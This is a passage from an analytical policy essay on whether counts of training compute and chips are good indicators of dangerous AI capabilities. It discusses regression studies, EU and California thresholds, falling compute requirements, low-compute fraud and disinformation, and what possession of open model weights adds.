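The period effect captures techniques that spread across the whole field between late 2022 and early 2025. The developer effect captures a firm's lasting advantage over small developers with the same compute, which Mertens and colleagues call its "secret sauce". They estimated it separately for ten major developers. The model effect captures whatever the other terms leave unexplained, such as the effect of a lucky experiment or a specialised purpose. The 0.79 means that a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by about 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

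The explanations overlap because the firms with the best techniques also tend to have the most chips. The share of variation that compute seems to explain therefore depends on whether it is added to the regression before or after the other factors. A Shapley decomposition averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. By this method, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models and 45% across the 122 models from major developers. In the full sample, about 47% of the variation remains in the model effect.

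Mertens and colleagues also report, from a different calculation, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They took the best model from the earliest period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best from the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used the regression to estimate how much of each model's score compute accounted for. The shares were 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

Compute can account for 88% of one very large model's score and still explain only 32% of the differences between models. The 88% matters more to an official judging whether a firm could build the best model in the world, which a firm without a huge stock of compute almost certainly could not. The 32% is a better guide to how good a model an unfamiliar firm will get from a known number of chips, though it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

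The frontier figure depends partly on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6, or about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times that of Llama 2 70B. OpenAI has not published the figure, and Mertens and colleagues say the outside estimates they used for large proprietary models are very uncertain. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of the chips in the example would need more than three years to perform that many operations, so the estimate is probably much too high.

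Correcting the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute would reduce the role of compute without overturning the finding. Between the two models, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by about 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, the developer effect +0.3 and the model effect −1.3. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as estimated and nothing else in the regression changed, compute would contribute about +2.1, still the largest part, and the model effect about −0.5. Compute also remained the main source of progress at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates.

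### What the efficiency gap does to the estimate

Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient developers do as well with a given amount of compute as small developers would with 61 times that amount. For DeepSeek, the multiple is only 2.3. They also find that models from the same developer differ widely. After allowing for compute and release period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency does as well as one at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute.

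Suppose a major developer trains a model on the 10,000 chips for 100 days, and the 41-fold spread is symmetric on a logarithmic scale. A model at the 90th percentile would then perform like a typical model trained with 6.4 times as much compute (6.4 × 6.4 is about 41), and a model at the 10th percentile would perform like a typical one trained with 1/6.4 as much. Models trained with the same 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like typical models trained with anything from about 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one in five would fall outside that range.

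The gap is smaller when measured in test scores. If the typical model scored 50%, the range would be about 35% to 65%. A large increase in compute raises the score only moderately, so a large difference in efficiency also changes it only moderately.

The range should be wider and probably lower for an unknown firm, since all the major developers got more from their compute than small developers did. It should also be wider for a specific skill. On a test of difficult mathematics, the 90th and 10th percentiles differed by a factor of 186. Dangerous capabilities are also usually specific skills, so a spread measured on a broad test may understate the uncertainty about them.

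The data end in March 2025. They exclude reasoning models because Mertens and colleagues had no figures for the compute these models use to work out an answer. When they added ten reasoning models as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor. Developers have relied much more on reasoning since then, so the 80–90% figure applies to an earlier generation of models.

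### The thresholds now in force

Laws in the EU and California set thresholds for training compute. The table compares these with the threshold in a revoked US order and shows how long the 10,000 chips would take to reach each one at 40% utilisation.

| Rule | Training compute | Status | Time for 10,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: mark of a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | In force | 7 hours |
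| EU: presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | In force | 29 days |
| California: frontier model | 10^26 operations | In force | 289 days |
| US Executive Order 14110: reporting | 10^26 operations | Revoked | 289 days |

The European Commission uses the lower EU figure to decide which models that generate language or images count as general-purpose. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer comes to expect that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a planned run before training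 ends.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. A request for information does not mean a company has broken the law. Amendments in July 2026 delayed other parts of the AI Act, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

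A firm that modifies somebody else's model can also become responsible for it under EU rules. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the rough test is whether the firm used more than a third as much compute as went into the original.

California's law, SB 53, sets a compute threshold ten times higher. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. According to the National Law Review, the most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a state department must review the definitions every year.

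President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in 2023 and also required reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. Heim and Koessler point out that a reporting rule like the one for clusters applies to "the mere possession" of infrastructure, whether or not the owner trains anything.

Some proposals for international treaties would regulate possession too. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Those four would prohibit training above limits of 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Two of the four would also prohibit clusters above 10^19 and 10^20 operations a second, respectively. The 10,000 chips have a combined rating of 10^19, exactly the lower limit. One proposal would regulate clusters of as few as 16 H100 chips.

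### The case for a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as a way to choose which models to examine. Heim and Koessler argue that any measure used for this purpose must be easy to obtain early, and that training compute is. A developer can estimate it before training begins, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists and count its users only after release. A company that rents out the chips can also check the estimate without learning the developer's trade secrets. Compute costs money, so a threshold mainly affects firms that can afford to comply. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts its training compute will usually get a less capable model.

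*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case for monitoring hardware. It argues that governments can detect large clusters, block access to chips, and count the chips people have, and that this is easier because few companies make chips.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be ruinous for small firms and mostly a waste of time. It proposes that governments test every model above a compute threshold and restrict only those that the tests show to be dangerous. This proposal is for risks that do not exist yet, which the article assumes will appear first in the models with the most compute. It accepts that a compute threshold is a poor tool for harms that smaller models already cause, such as sexual images of people who never consented.

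### What a count of operations misses

Sara Hooker, the best-known critic of compute thresholds, published an essay against them in 2024, when she was head of Cohere's research laboratory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". According to a summary by Cohere, which has a commercial interest in the rules, she argues that developers can make a model more capable with cleaner data, a better architecture or more post-training. She also argues that the harm a model does depends partly on what its training data contained and where people use it.

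Cohere's evidence includes small models that outperform much larger ones, such as Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion weights and outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the number of weights alone doesn't determine training compute. By the 6 × N × D formula, a model with a twentieth of the weights takes as much compute if its developer trains it on twenty times as much text. Cohere also objected that models existing at the time were unlikely to meet the thresholds, so regulators would overlook present risks. That objection is now out of date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that by April 2025 about 30 public models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26.

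Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes a more damaging objection in an article with policy writers from Google DeepMind. A compute threshold counts all operations equally, but some improve a model far more than others. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute. Since then, developers have put more compute into reasoning training, which rewards a model for solving problems step by step. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-high scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, which Epoch AI thinks it was built from. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high work longer on each answer.

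DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, is firmer evidence because Epoch AI can compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%, and the reinforcement learning took only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Some of the compute that shapes a model never appears in its total at all:

- Reward models judge a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may use a great deal of compute to train and run them, but the usual counts leave it out.
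- Synthetic data is training material that another model has written. Generating it took about a quarter as much compute as the whole pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute, but the US order did not.
- In distillation, the student's total usually omits the compute that went into the teacher.
- Tools such as web search and programming software can make a finished model much more useful with no further training.

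Synthetic data may also explain some of the efficiency differences that Mertens and colleagues found. Microsoft ranked among the most efficient developers, with a multiple of 60.5, but it used a stronger OpenAI model to write training data for phi-4. Some of Microsoft's apparent skill may therefore be due to the compute OpenAI used to build that model.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares threshold rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and finds that none attaches any duty to the compute a model uses while answering. Ansari suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many attempts or reasons for longer, but he gives no measurement for this example. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also says that extra compute at this stage could make a model below the threshold more capable than others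 above it, but warns that the gains level off. For example, a model like GPT-4 might be unable to make good use of most of the compute if given 100,000 times the usual amount per answer.

This is a serious problem for a law that counts only training compute, but a less serious one for an official who counts chips. A firm needs chips both to train models and to run them at length, so a large stock still adds to what the firm can do.

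### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a better model that probably needed less training compute. Each earlier whole-numbered generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, but GPT-5 broke this pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, even though it outperformed the older model on many useful tasks such as programming and search. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures.

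Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of reasoning training, which let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and it was under competitive pressure to release something soon.

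A regulator who had expected the old pattern to continue could easily have missed GPT-5. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* described a threshold between GPT-4's compute and what people then expected for GPT-5 as an example of a sensible rule. If the regulator had set that threshold at ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-5 might well have gone untested. Epoch AI thought the reversal would be temporary and expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon exhaust the gains they could get from reasoning training with little compute.

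OpenAI's total use of compute almost certainly did not fall. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, and that GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5, counting the experiments behind it. The rapid growth in OpenAI's stock of chips was a better sign of what was coming than its final training runs, which on their own made the company look as if it was scaling back.

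### What a filter has to get right

Supporters reply that a filter only has to identify whom to examine, because later tests can determine which safeguards a model needs. Epoch AI accepts that compute could still identify which models deserve scrutiny, but worries that it may become less reliable even for that purpose.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of putting 98 statements to 166 experts in autumn 2024. The experts disagreed about what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. The experts were not asked whether thresholds were appropriate at all, so the results may overstate support for them.

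If a compute threshold only selects which models to examine, missing a dangerous model is much worse than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork and testing, while a dangerous model below it may never be examined. Most of the technical objections concern the more serious error, because they involve models that are more capable than their compute suggests.

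A regulator can reduce these misses by lowering the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can be equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 20, so a tenfold cut would allow for much of it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore give regulators about twice as many models to examine, which seems reasonable. However, no practical threshold would catch a dangerous model that needs very little compute.

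Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year, while the number captured by a fixed threshold would grow quickly. But as the largest runs grow, a moving threshold would stop covering models trained with a given amount of compute, even if those models are still dangerous.

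Including post-training in compute totals, as the EU and California do, now looks better than counting only pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and seldom more than about 14%. That was sensible in 2024, but R1-Zero has already exceeded those figures, and according to Epoch AI, developers have been increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months.

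### Chips without a training run

A purchase of chips does not show that the buyer is training a model. The firm may be using the chips to answer customers' requests or run experiments, or they may be idle while it waits for a building or a power supply. A single large training run also needs fast links between the chips, which a firm that runs many small jobs does not need.

Answering one query takes very little compute, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that serving a popular model to customers can take several orders of magnitude more compute in total than training it. For their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that 40% of the world's AI compute goes to training models that developers release, falling to 30% in 2027, and that the rest goes to uses such as experiments and serving customers. A single firm's share may be far from this assumed average.

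The final training run can account for a small part of a developer's spending on research compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that pre-training GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, or 4% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development in 2024. A note to Epoch's article suggests a cost closer to $500 million, which would be 10%. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments and other models.

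Over a full year at 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, enough to pass California's threshold if all of it went to a single run. If the owner gave its largest run the same share of compute, between 4% and 10%, that run would use between 5 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and might not reach even the EU's threshold.

The owner could still move chips from customers to training. That might reduce its revenue and require new network equipment, but the owner would not need to make another purchase that an official could notice. The number of chips is therefore a better guide to the most the owner could do next year than to what it is doing now. An official can learn more about current use by finding out whether the owner has customers. A rental company with thousands of customers probably has few chips to spare, while a firm with as many chips and no customers is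 either doing research or paying for idle machines.

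## Dangerous capabilities that need little compute

Counting chips does not help identify a dangerous actor whose purchases are unremarkable. Such an actor might be using a small specialised model that never needed much compute, or it might have reached a capability that once required a frontier laboratory's budget, a few years later and for much less money.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's specialised model for predicting the shapes of proteins, needed very little compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) puts its training at 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One of the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could do this training in three days at 40% utilisation. AlphaFold is a research tool, but Pilz and colleagues warn that similar models could help someone develop biological weapons, and records of chip purchases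 would not reveal who was training one. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. For those capabilities, a chip count is informative at first but becomes less so as training gets cheaper.

### How a capability gets cheaper

In the extended version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues describe training with two functions:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

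Here i is the money a developer spends, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the resulting model. The function f_h improves when chips deliver more operations per dollar, which doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The function f_a improves when developers find methods that get more performance from each operation. Both kinds of improvement together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

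When hardware provides more compute per dollar, or algorithms need less compute to reach the same performance, more actors can afford a given level of performance. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. An actor that keeps spending the same amount also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. A large developer therefore reaches a new capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and then an individual or university group. By the time these smaller actors reach it, the large developer has a more powerful model.

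Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and a smaller actor can afford 10^24. That is the difference between running about 29,000 of the example chips for 100 days and running about 290. The smaller actor has to wait until the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. If it falls by a factor r each year, then:

years to wait = log(100) / log(r)

With r = 6, the smaller actor needs 2.6 years to match the large developer's current model. By then, the performance effect makes the large developer's 10^26 FLOP equivalent to 10^28 FLOP today, so it is still a hundredfold ahead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compute for the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If the large developer also increases its training compute at that rate, it will be about 6,000-fold ahead after the 2.6 years.

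The smaller actor's budget is probably fixed in dollars rather than in computing operations, in which case cheaper chips would shorten its wait from 2.6 years to about 2.2.

Pilz and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that everyone's spending stays constant, that improvements reach everyone equally, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. In practice, large developers have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best techniques private, which widens their lead. Small actors can narrow that lead by downloading published weights.

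### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers' estimates of r differ by a factor of twenty. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance fell threefold each year. It used language models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and its main method gives a sixfold fall a year. Ho later reviewed these and other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave tenfold as his best guess.

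The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt to the development of more advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, the analysis fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year in the median trend, and 60-fold in an average that gives more weight to the levels the author trusted most.

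| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Wait for a 10^24 budget | Date, counting from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2024 study led by Ho | 4.2 years | March 2031 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.6 years | July 2029 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 years | January 2029 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years | August 2028 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years | February 2028 |

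The dates are far less exact than they look. Ho gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold, which implies a wait of 14 months to more than six years.

The disagreement is partly due to a shortage of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score so well on most tests that the tests cannot track progress over many years. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute, which would imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls more than 200-million-fold a year. Statistical models are less sensitive to such pairs but depend on assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this was an error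 and that, without it, the estimated growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Developers also tune their models to do well on tests. One commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that a 16- to 26-fold fall was reasonable or slightly high for the compute needed to reach a given test score, but that it overestimated real progress. The estimates also aren't fully independent, since MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute and Ho worked on two of the others. Their agreement that the compute requirement falls several-fold a year is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though I would be surprised if the true rate of decline were close to zero.

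Small actors may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions of the period on small models. With help from other published estimates, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, compared with the 22,000-fold gain in Ho's 2024 study. They think most of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, because its advantage over older designs grows with scale. But the gain of under a hundredfold applies at around 10^15 FLOP, which one of the example chips would finish in a few seconds, so an actor with 10^24 FLOP is not small in this sense.

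The measured rate depends on the starting point, which is a bigger problem for the worked example. Gundlach and colleagues consider mixture of experts, a common refinement of the transformer that runs only part of the model on each token. These models seem to become 63% more efficient every year relative to designs older than the transformer as developers scale them up, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer is constant at about twofold. A fast rate in the past therefore doesn't guarantee that the next models will need less than today's 10^26 FLOP. However, Ho points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and he suspects that better data explains the improvement.

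If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, regulators will have to keep lowering their thresholds to cover it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) points out. If it falls sixfold each year, the threshold for a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would have to drop to about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, which is below the EU's mark for a general-purpose model of any kind. Training could also move to small clusters that nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute-based rules would probably stop working.

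### Harms with a fixed requirement, and contests

A small actor that reaches a capability three years late may still be able to do all the harm it wants, or it may find that its opponents are three years ahead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a mathematical test for telling these situations apart. They compare a developer that spends the same amount every year with one whose spending grows exponentially, and ask whether the gap between them eventually closes on some measure of performance P:

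P(b^t × C) − P(a^t × C) → 0 as t increases

Effective compute is compute multiplied by gains in efficiency. Both developers start with the same amount, C. Each year, the small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a, and the large developer's grows by a larger factor, b. The gap is the difference between their values of P after t years.

The gap between the two developers eventually closes on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, because both get so close to the ceiling that the remaining difference is negligible. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap usually persists or widens, unless the measure rises extremely slowly with compute C, more slowly than log(log C).

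As models improve, the gap between a small developer's model and a large developer's can shrink on one measure and grow on another. Suppose the small developer's model makes an error on 2% of the steps in a task and the large developer's on 1%, a difference of one percentage point. If any error makes the whole task fail, the small developer's model has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps, and the large developer's a task of about 69. If both developers then cut their error rates tenfold, the difference in error rates shrinks to a tenth of a percentage point, but the task lengths grow to about 350 and 690 steps, which are about ten times as far apart as before.

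Fogelson and colleagues note, for example, that a cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a bigger computer is no longer useful for beating humans at chess, though it is still useful for beating other chess programs.

They suggest that some dangerous capabilities, such as automating a phishing campaign (sending deceptive messages to steal money or passwords) or guiding a novice through the key steps of a weapons project, need only a fixed level of model ability. Once the harm is feasible, a better model adds little. Other capabilities have no obvious ceiling, including how many targets an attacker can handle and how quickly it adapts to an active defender. Fraud can belong to either group. A fraudulent message to someone with no protection only has to be good enough to deceive them, but one sent to a bank may have to get past filters that the bank keeps improving.

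When a harm requires a fixed level of capability, compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as the amount needed to reach that level falls. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 organisations could build a dangerous system, and all 10 were among the 100 with large clusters. Suppose the compute needed falls until 40 organisations without large clusters can build the system too. An organisation with a large cluster still has a 10% chance of being capable, but the chance for one without has risen from zero to 4.4%, so the official can no longer clear those 900 organisations by checking their purchases. The likelihood ratio for owning a large cluster has dropped from 11 to about 2.

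In a contest, a large stock of compute remains informative for as long as its owner can use it to gain an advantage, by training a better model than its rivals and running more copies of it. Export controls on chips can therefore hold back a rival for as long as the controls last. But Fogelson and colleagues expect the controls only to delay a harm that has a fixed requirement.

Their result concerns the very long run, and the gap can widen for years before it closes. The result also depends on at least some improvements in methods continuing to reach small developers. It gives officials a reason to expect chip counts to become less useful as a sign of certain harms, but it doesn't show when that will happen.

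### Fraud and disinformation on ten old chips

Some harms may already require very little compute. In *Small models, big threats*, a study from the US research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) examined how much compute a criminal would need to run existing models. He averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face over six tests. The best model scored 52%, so 35% was a respectable result. Over about a year, the model size needed to score 35%, measured in number of weights, fell roughly tenfold. Puri appears to have collected the data around May 2025. Smaller models need less compute to run, but a developer may have used just as much compute to train them on more text.

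Puri then simulated four campaigns based on real cases:

- a fraud in which criminals impersonated a company's staff by email and stole over $46 million
- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around Britain's Brexit referendum
- telephone fraud using cloned voices
- extortion using fake sexual images

He divided each campaign into pieces of text, sound and images, and measured how much computing each piece took on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Because he was unsure of details such as message length, he repeated the calculation many times with different values. He also widened the range tenfold in both directions to allow for work he had left out and for more efficient software. Ten V100s would be enough for even the highest estimate for every campaign, and they cost a few thousand dollars second-hand.

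He reports that every ordinary use of AI he compared with the campaigns needed more compute than they did, but his own figures suggest that the two overlap. Generating text takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so his assumptions for the Brexit campaign imply between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP. He estimates that transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18, and training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10^18 to 10^19. Some ordinary uses therefore need much less compute than the campaign, and others need much more. This strengthens his conclusion, because any limit on compute that stopped the campaigns would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

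The main weakness in Puri's argument is the assumption that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the job. He cites fairly good evidence for persuasion, including an experiment in which models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In other studies, people spotted fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The evidence for fraudulent email is less direct because it comes from Claude 3.5, a larger commercial model. Some small open models have since overtaken Claude 3.5 in a general ranking of chatbots.

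The simulation also leaves out much of the crime. Puri's email fraudster already has access to the company's accounts, which may be the hardest part, and matching a political campaign's number of posts does not mean the posts would change anyone's mind. His study is good evidence that a shortage of chips would not stop these campaigns, but much weaker evidence that anyone with ten old chips could carry them out.

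Compute can still limit the scale of some harms. Puri accepts this for mass surveillance and drone swarms, where more compute means more damage. Officials looking for signs of these two threats should therefore still count how many chips an actor has.

### How much warning large developers provide

Pilz and colleagues argue that large buyers are worth watching even if small ones eventually catch up, because new dangers will usually appear in the large buyers' models first, giving everyone else time to prepare. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call this time the "critical period". They want large developers to test for dangerous capabilities and warn governments, but they claim only that this oversight works "at least for a time".

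The length of that period depends on how far behind the next actor is. An actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about 25 months if the compute required falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, and 10 months if it falls 16-fold. Recent cases suggest the shorter figures are more realistic. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek as getting close to OpenAI's o1 within months, using less training compute and possibly copying from other models' outputs. Fogelson and colleagues report that open models have often been less than a year behind the best closed ones.

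A year is therefore a reasonable planning estimate for how long a well-funded follower will take to match a new capability. An individual would take much longer to train a model from scratch, but won't have to if one of the followers publishes its weights.

Governments get less warning than the full lag between leader and follower, because the warning starts only when someone recognises the danger and reports it. Developers may miss dangerous capabilities in testing, and some become apparent only after many people have used the model. If a follower is 12 months behind and the leader takes four months to find and report the danger, governments have eight months of warning.

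Whether eight months is enough depends on the danger. A software company can often fix a known flaw in that time, and the leading developer can help by giving defenders a stronger model than attackers have, or more copies. Biological threats are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They suggest controlling other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA, but a government that starts writing those rules only after the warning may well finish too late.

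Some dangers also come without warning. A specialised model that needs as little compute as AlphaFold could appear first in a small laboratory, before any large developer hasEncountered the danger and warned others. And if a leading developer publishes its model's weights before anyone has found the danger, every other actor with suitable hardware gets the capability at the same time.

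## What possession of model weights adds

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Eight of the chips in the earlier example would need 57 years to do that much training. But a server with eight of these chips can run a model with a trillion weights as soon as someone copies the file onto it, provided the chips have enough memory. An actor that obtains the weights therefore skips training, which is the step easiest to detect from records of chip purchases.

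### What the holder gets

To run a model, the holder of the weights also needs a short description of its design, which developers of open-weight models normally publish. The holder can then run many copies at once, connect the model to other software, and fine-tune it for a new purpose.

The developer cannot see what people do with a model they run themselves. A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, repair safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a company permanently loses these options when it publishes its weights. Honest users also benefit from this independence, because they can keep their data on their own machines and no supplier can alter or discontinue a model they rely on.

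Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and the weights store the effects of this training. Z.ai, another Chinese company, makes the open-weight model GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that it seemed to resist "jailbreaking" (prompts designed to get past its refusals) better than other Chinese open models. But CAISI adds that people who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get round its safeguards. They can fine-tune the refusals away at little cost. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for something else.

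A model's weights file does not include the training data or the code that produced the model. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes open weights, which let others run a model, from a fully open-source release, which also includes the data and code that would let them build a similar one. The file also leaves out most of the developer's know-how, including which experiments failed and why. Someone who has the weights can study the finished model's design but cannot reliably work out how it was made.

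### From one server to thousands of copies

To run a model at a useful speed, its holder normally has to fit all the weights into the memory of the chips:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight

A model with one trillion weights takes up 1 TB at one byte per weight. A server with eight 141 GB chips has 1,128 GB of memory, which leaves about 128 GB for the text the model is processing. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), so it would need three of these servers at one byte per weight, or two at half a byte. Using fewer bytes per weight usually makes a model slightly less accurate.

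No rule now in force would pick out an owner of eight chips. Even the strictest treaty proposal mentioned earlier starts at 16.

Chips matter again when the holder wants to use the model a great deal. In one of its tests, AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt to attack a simulated company network. Suppose that a trillion-weight model uses a twentieth of its weights on each token, as a mixture-of-experts model might. At two operations per weight, each token takes 10^11 FLOP and a full attempt takes 10^19. Suppose also that the chips reach 10% of their rated speed, because generating text makes poorer use of them than training does:

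10^19 ÷ (8 × 10^15 × 0.1) = 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours

One server could therefore make about seven attempts a day. The firm with 10,000 chips could fill 1,250 servers and make about 8,600 a day. The real figures depend heavily on the software and on how much text the model has to reprocess, but the ratio between the two holders' totals would stay about the same.

A single loaded model can work on many tasks at once, so officials should estimate the total number of tokens an actor can generate rather than count copies of the model. One server is enough to advise one person or to attack a few networks slowly. An actor that wants to attack thousands of organisations in a week needs a data centre or a large account with a provider that has one, and either is much easier to notice than a single server.

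### Are weights different from centrifuge parts?

Libya could not turn its centrifuge parts into a working plant. People who worry about actors acquiring model weights argue that weights are different because they are a finished product, the holder can rent the hardware to run them, and adapting them takes little skill. If this is right, the third of the four premises, that the actor can turn the input into a working system, is true of nearly anyone who has the weights.

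An attacker needs more than a model's weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Chinese developers as giving the weights away and selling the other technology around them, which would make little sense as a business if customers needed only the weights. However, the missing parts are mostly ordinary goods such as servers, hosting and software, which many companies sell, unlike rotors for uranium centrifuges.

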